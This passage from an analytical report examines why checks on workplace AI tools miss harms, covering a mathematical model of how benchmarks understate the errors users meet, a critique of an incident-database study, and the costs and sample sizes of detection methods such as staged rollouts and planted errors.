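The design of the checks does not explain every failure. A review of the Amazon agent's permissions could have shown that it was able to delete a live environment. Any of the officers who approved the West Midlands report could have looked up the match. In hiring, an auditor could calculate the impact ratio for each position instead of pooling employers. Some of the data protection assessments the ICO examined were unfinished.

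Even careful checks would have missed other effects, such as changes in the doctors' unaided performance and the declining value of tailored letters, because these were outside the checks' scope.

Higher medical bills fall into both groups, because comparing billing codes with the medical records can expose unjustified codes but not the extra spending that comes from correct ones.

The bank's job cuts are different again, because ordinary management seems to have failed there. The cuts were outside the four checks, but companies reviewed staffing forecasts long before AI. Adding a staffing question to a model safety test would be an odd response.

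### Why users can meet more errors than a benchmark reports

An accuracy figure can mislead even if nobody's behaviour changes, because a model that answers one question correctly may get a very similar one wrong. The economist Joshua Gans describes the consequences of this unevenness mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the tool has the right answer only at scattered points. It estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The estimate is good near a known point and worst in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/6, so wider gaps mean larger errors.

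A benchmark that takes one question from each gap gives wide and narrow gaps equal weight. Users' tasks can fall anywhere along the line, so more of them land in the wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. In general:

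squared error that users meet = squared error on the benchmark × (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. For the bridge it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and 5 × (1 + 0.36) gives the 6.8 metres. Here are three invented tools, all with an average gap of 3 units:

| Gaps in what the tool knows | CV | Share of tasks in the widest gap | Average gap that a task falls into | Users' squared error, relative to the benchmark |
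|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 3 units | 0 | No gap is wider than the others | 3 | The same |
| Four of 1.5 units, one of 9 | 1 | 60% | 6 | 2 times |
| Nine of 1 unit, one of 21 | 2 | 70% | 15 | 5 times |

All three tools would get the same benchmark score. The last column gives squared errors, so the typical size of a mistake grows less, by a factor of about 1.4 when CV is 1 and 2.2 when it is 2. The model gives a CV of 1 when known points are scattered at random. Gans mostly considers values between 0 and 1 but notes that the analysis extends to wider spreads.

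Adding more known points at random shrinks all the gaps but doesn't change the ratio, so at a CV of 1 users would still see twice the benchmark's squared error. The developer has to fill the widest gaps first to lower the ratio. A warning when a task falls into a wide gap would also help, because users could then do that task themselves.

This result is theoretical, and the multipliers in the table come from a formula, not from tests of real tools. It also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If developers concentrate on common tasks and users mostly bring common tasks, users may meet fewer errors than the benchmark suggests. A buyer that tests a tool on a random sample of its own work avoids the problem, at least until staff start using the tool for something else. A question about an obscure football fixture could easily fall into a wide gap, and no one at West Midlands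 Police had tested Copilot on such questions.

### What a study of 1,256 incidents can and cannot show

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) concluded that a mismatch between the tool and what workers wanted had caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or about 83%. They started with 1,256 incidents in a public database that relies mostly on news reports, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick out 286 that happened at work. The 214 are those they could match to tasks they had asked workers about.

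The study measured mismatch with 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative and practical. For tasks they knew well, 202 workers rated which traits they would want in an AI tool. GPT-5 then read the news reports and judged whether the tool had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without it. In legal work, for example, lawyers wanted a practical tool and got an imaginative one that invented court cases.

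The 83% figure is weak evidence that mismatches caused the incidents. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was a tool that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". This is close to saying that the tool made a mistake, which is probably true of most incidents. Checking 12 pairs of traits also gives many chances to find at least one mismatch. The study does not compare the incidents with uses of AI in which nothing went wrong. If mismatches are just as common in those uses, they do not explain the incidents.

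GPT-5's judgements about cause are another weak point, because a newspaper article rarely contains enough detail to work out what would have happened with a different tool. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 incidents and mostly agreed with GPT-5, but they reviewed its answers before reaching their own, and automation bias tends to appear under those conditions. Even if they had judged independently, agreement would show only that people read the articles the same way, not that they read them correctly.

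News reports are also a poor source of evidence on harm that is slow or spread across many people. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss workers' everyday experiences, and participants in the NIST workshops made a similar complaint about incident monitoring in general. News outlets report on a lawyer who cites an invented case, but not on a $1.30 increase in the bill for a clinic visit. An organisation that relied on incident reports could miss much of what happened in these nine cases. The study is more useful as a reason to ask workers what they need before buying a tool, which takes little effort and would be sensible even if the true share were far below 83%.

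### How to detect each kind of problem, and what it costs

No single measure would have caught all of these problems. The table lists the most promising ones:

| Measure | What it could detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the tool in some teams first, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest | Longer hours, more faults, savings that fall short | Other teams wait, and someone has to collect figures before the rollout |
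| Have people regularly work without the tool | Lost skill or effort | Worse results in the meantime, if the tool helps |
| Plant known errors in the work that reviewers see | Reviewers who have stopped reading closely | Staff time, resentment, and the risk that a planted error escapes |
| Have a second person judge a sample without seeing the AI's answer | Biased shortlists, inflated billing codes | Paying for the same work twice |
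| Record which claims came from AI | False statements that colleagues pass on | Extra effort, and a reason for some staff to hide their AI use |
| Combine data from many organisations | Higher spending, repeated rejections | Privacy rules, and no obvious organisation to pay for it |

A staged rollout gives the best evidence of cause. Whole teams should get the tool together, unlike in the Microsoft experiment, so that researchers can see whether managers shorten deadlines. The comparison should also include time spent on checking and corrections. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why real gains fall short of forecasts: fewer people use the tool than expected, nobody planned for the time needed to check its output, and vendors and evaluators measure different things. A staged rollout would not detect effects that reach teams with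 and without the tool at the same time, such as the declining value of tailored letters.

Small organisations will struggle to collect enough data. A standard approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

cases needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 3,400 in each group to detect a fall half as large. Both numbers would be higher if results vary a lot between doctors.

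The same arithmetic makes periodic work without the tool harder than it sounds. Suppose a hospital switches its polyp detector off for one examination in 20, and the tool adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate. In every 1,000 examinations, doctors would work unaided in 50 and miss adenomas in about four patients in whom the tool would have helped find them. That may be acceptable, but the hospital would need more than 16,000 examinations to accumulate 820 unaided ones. Hospitals would have to pool their results, or use simulators and accept that doctors may try harder in a test. Periodic unaided work may be worthwhile even if it doesn't provide a reliable measurement. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends giving workers enough real review work, and enough experience of the AI failing, to keep their checking skills current.

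Planting errors requires fewer cases. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, but catching 75 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 66% to 82%. Planting 100 errors would be enough to notice that reviewers had gone from reading everything to reading a fifth. Somebody must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss. For medical records or live software, it would be safer to plant the errors in copies.

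Surveys look cheaper, but a participant in one of the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Another participant complained that approval for a field study can take months, even when the study is exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Rao and colleagues also report that it is hard to hire staff who know what to monitor. A premortem is a reasonable start for an organisation with little money. The team imagines that the project has already failed and lists possible reasons, much as the Assist team did with its thought experiments. Kroll and colleagues caution that appointing an official critic has little effect if coworkers treat the criticism as a formality.

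Someone also has to decide in advance what the organisation will do about a bad result. Engineers who run large websites often agree with management on how much downtime is acceptable, and they can delay new features once a site exceeds that limit. A hospital could agree to retrain its doctors if their detection rate without AI fell by a set amount. Without such an agreement, a manager can explain the result away or do nothing.

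The main obstacle to checking for costs that fall outside the organisation is access to data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers monitor changes in the tool while the organisations that adopt it monitor safety in their own workflows, but it warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. A clinic has no reason to pay for a study that might lower its income, and insurers, who do have a reason, lack the recordings. A regulator could require both to give independent researchers a sample of their data. This would cost far less than recording every visit specifically for a study, but patients would have to trust the researchers with their conversations.
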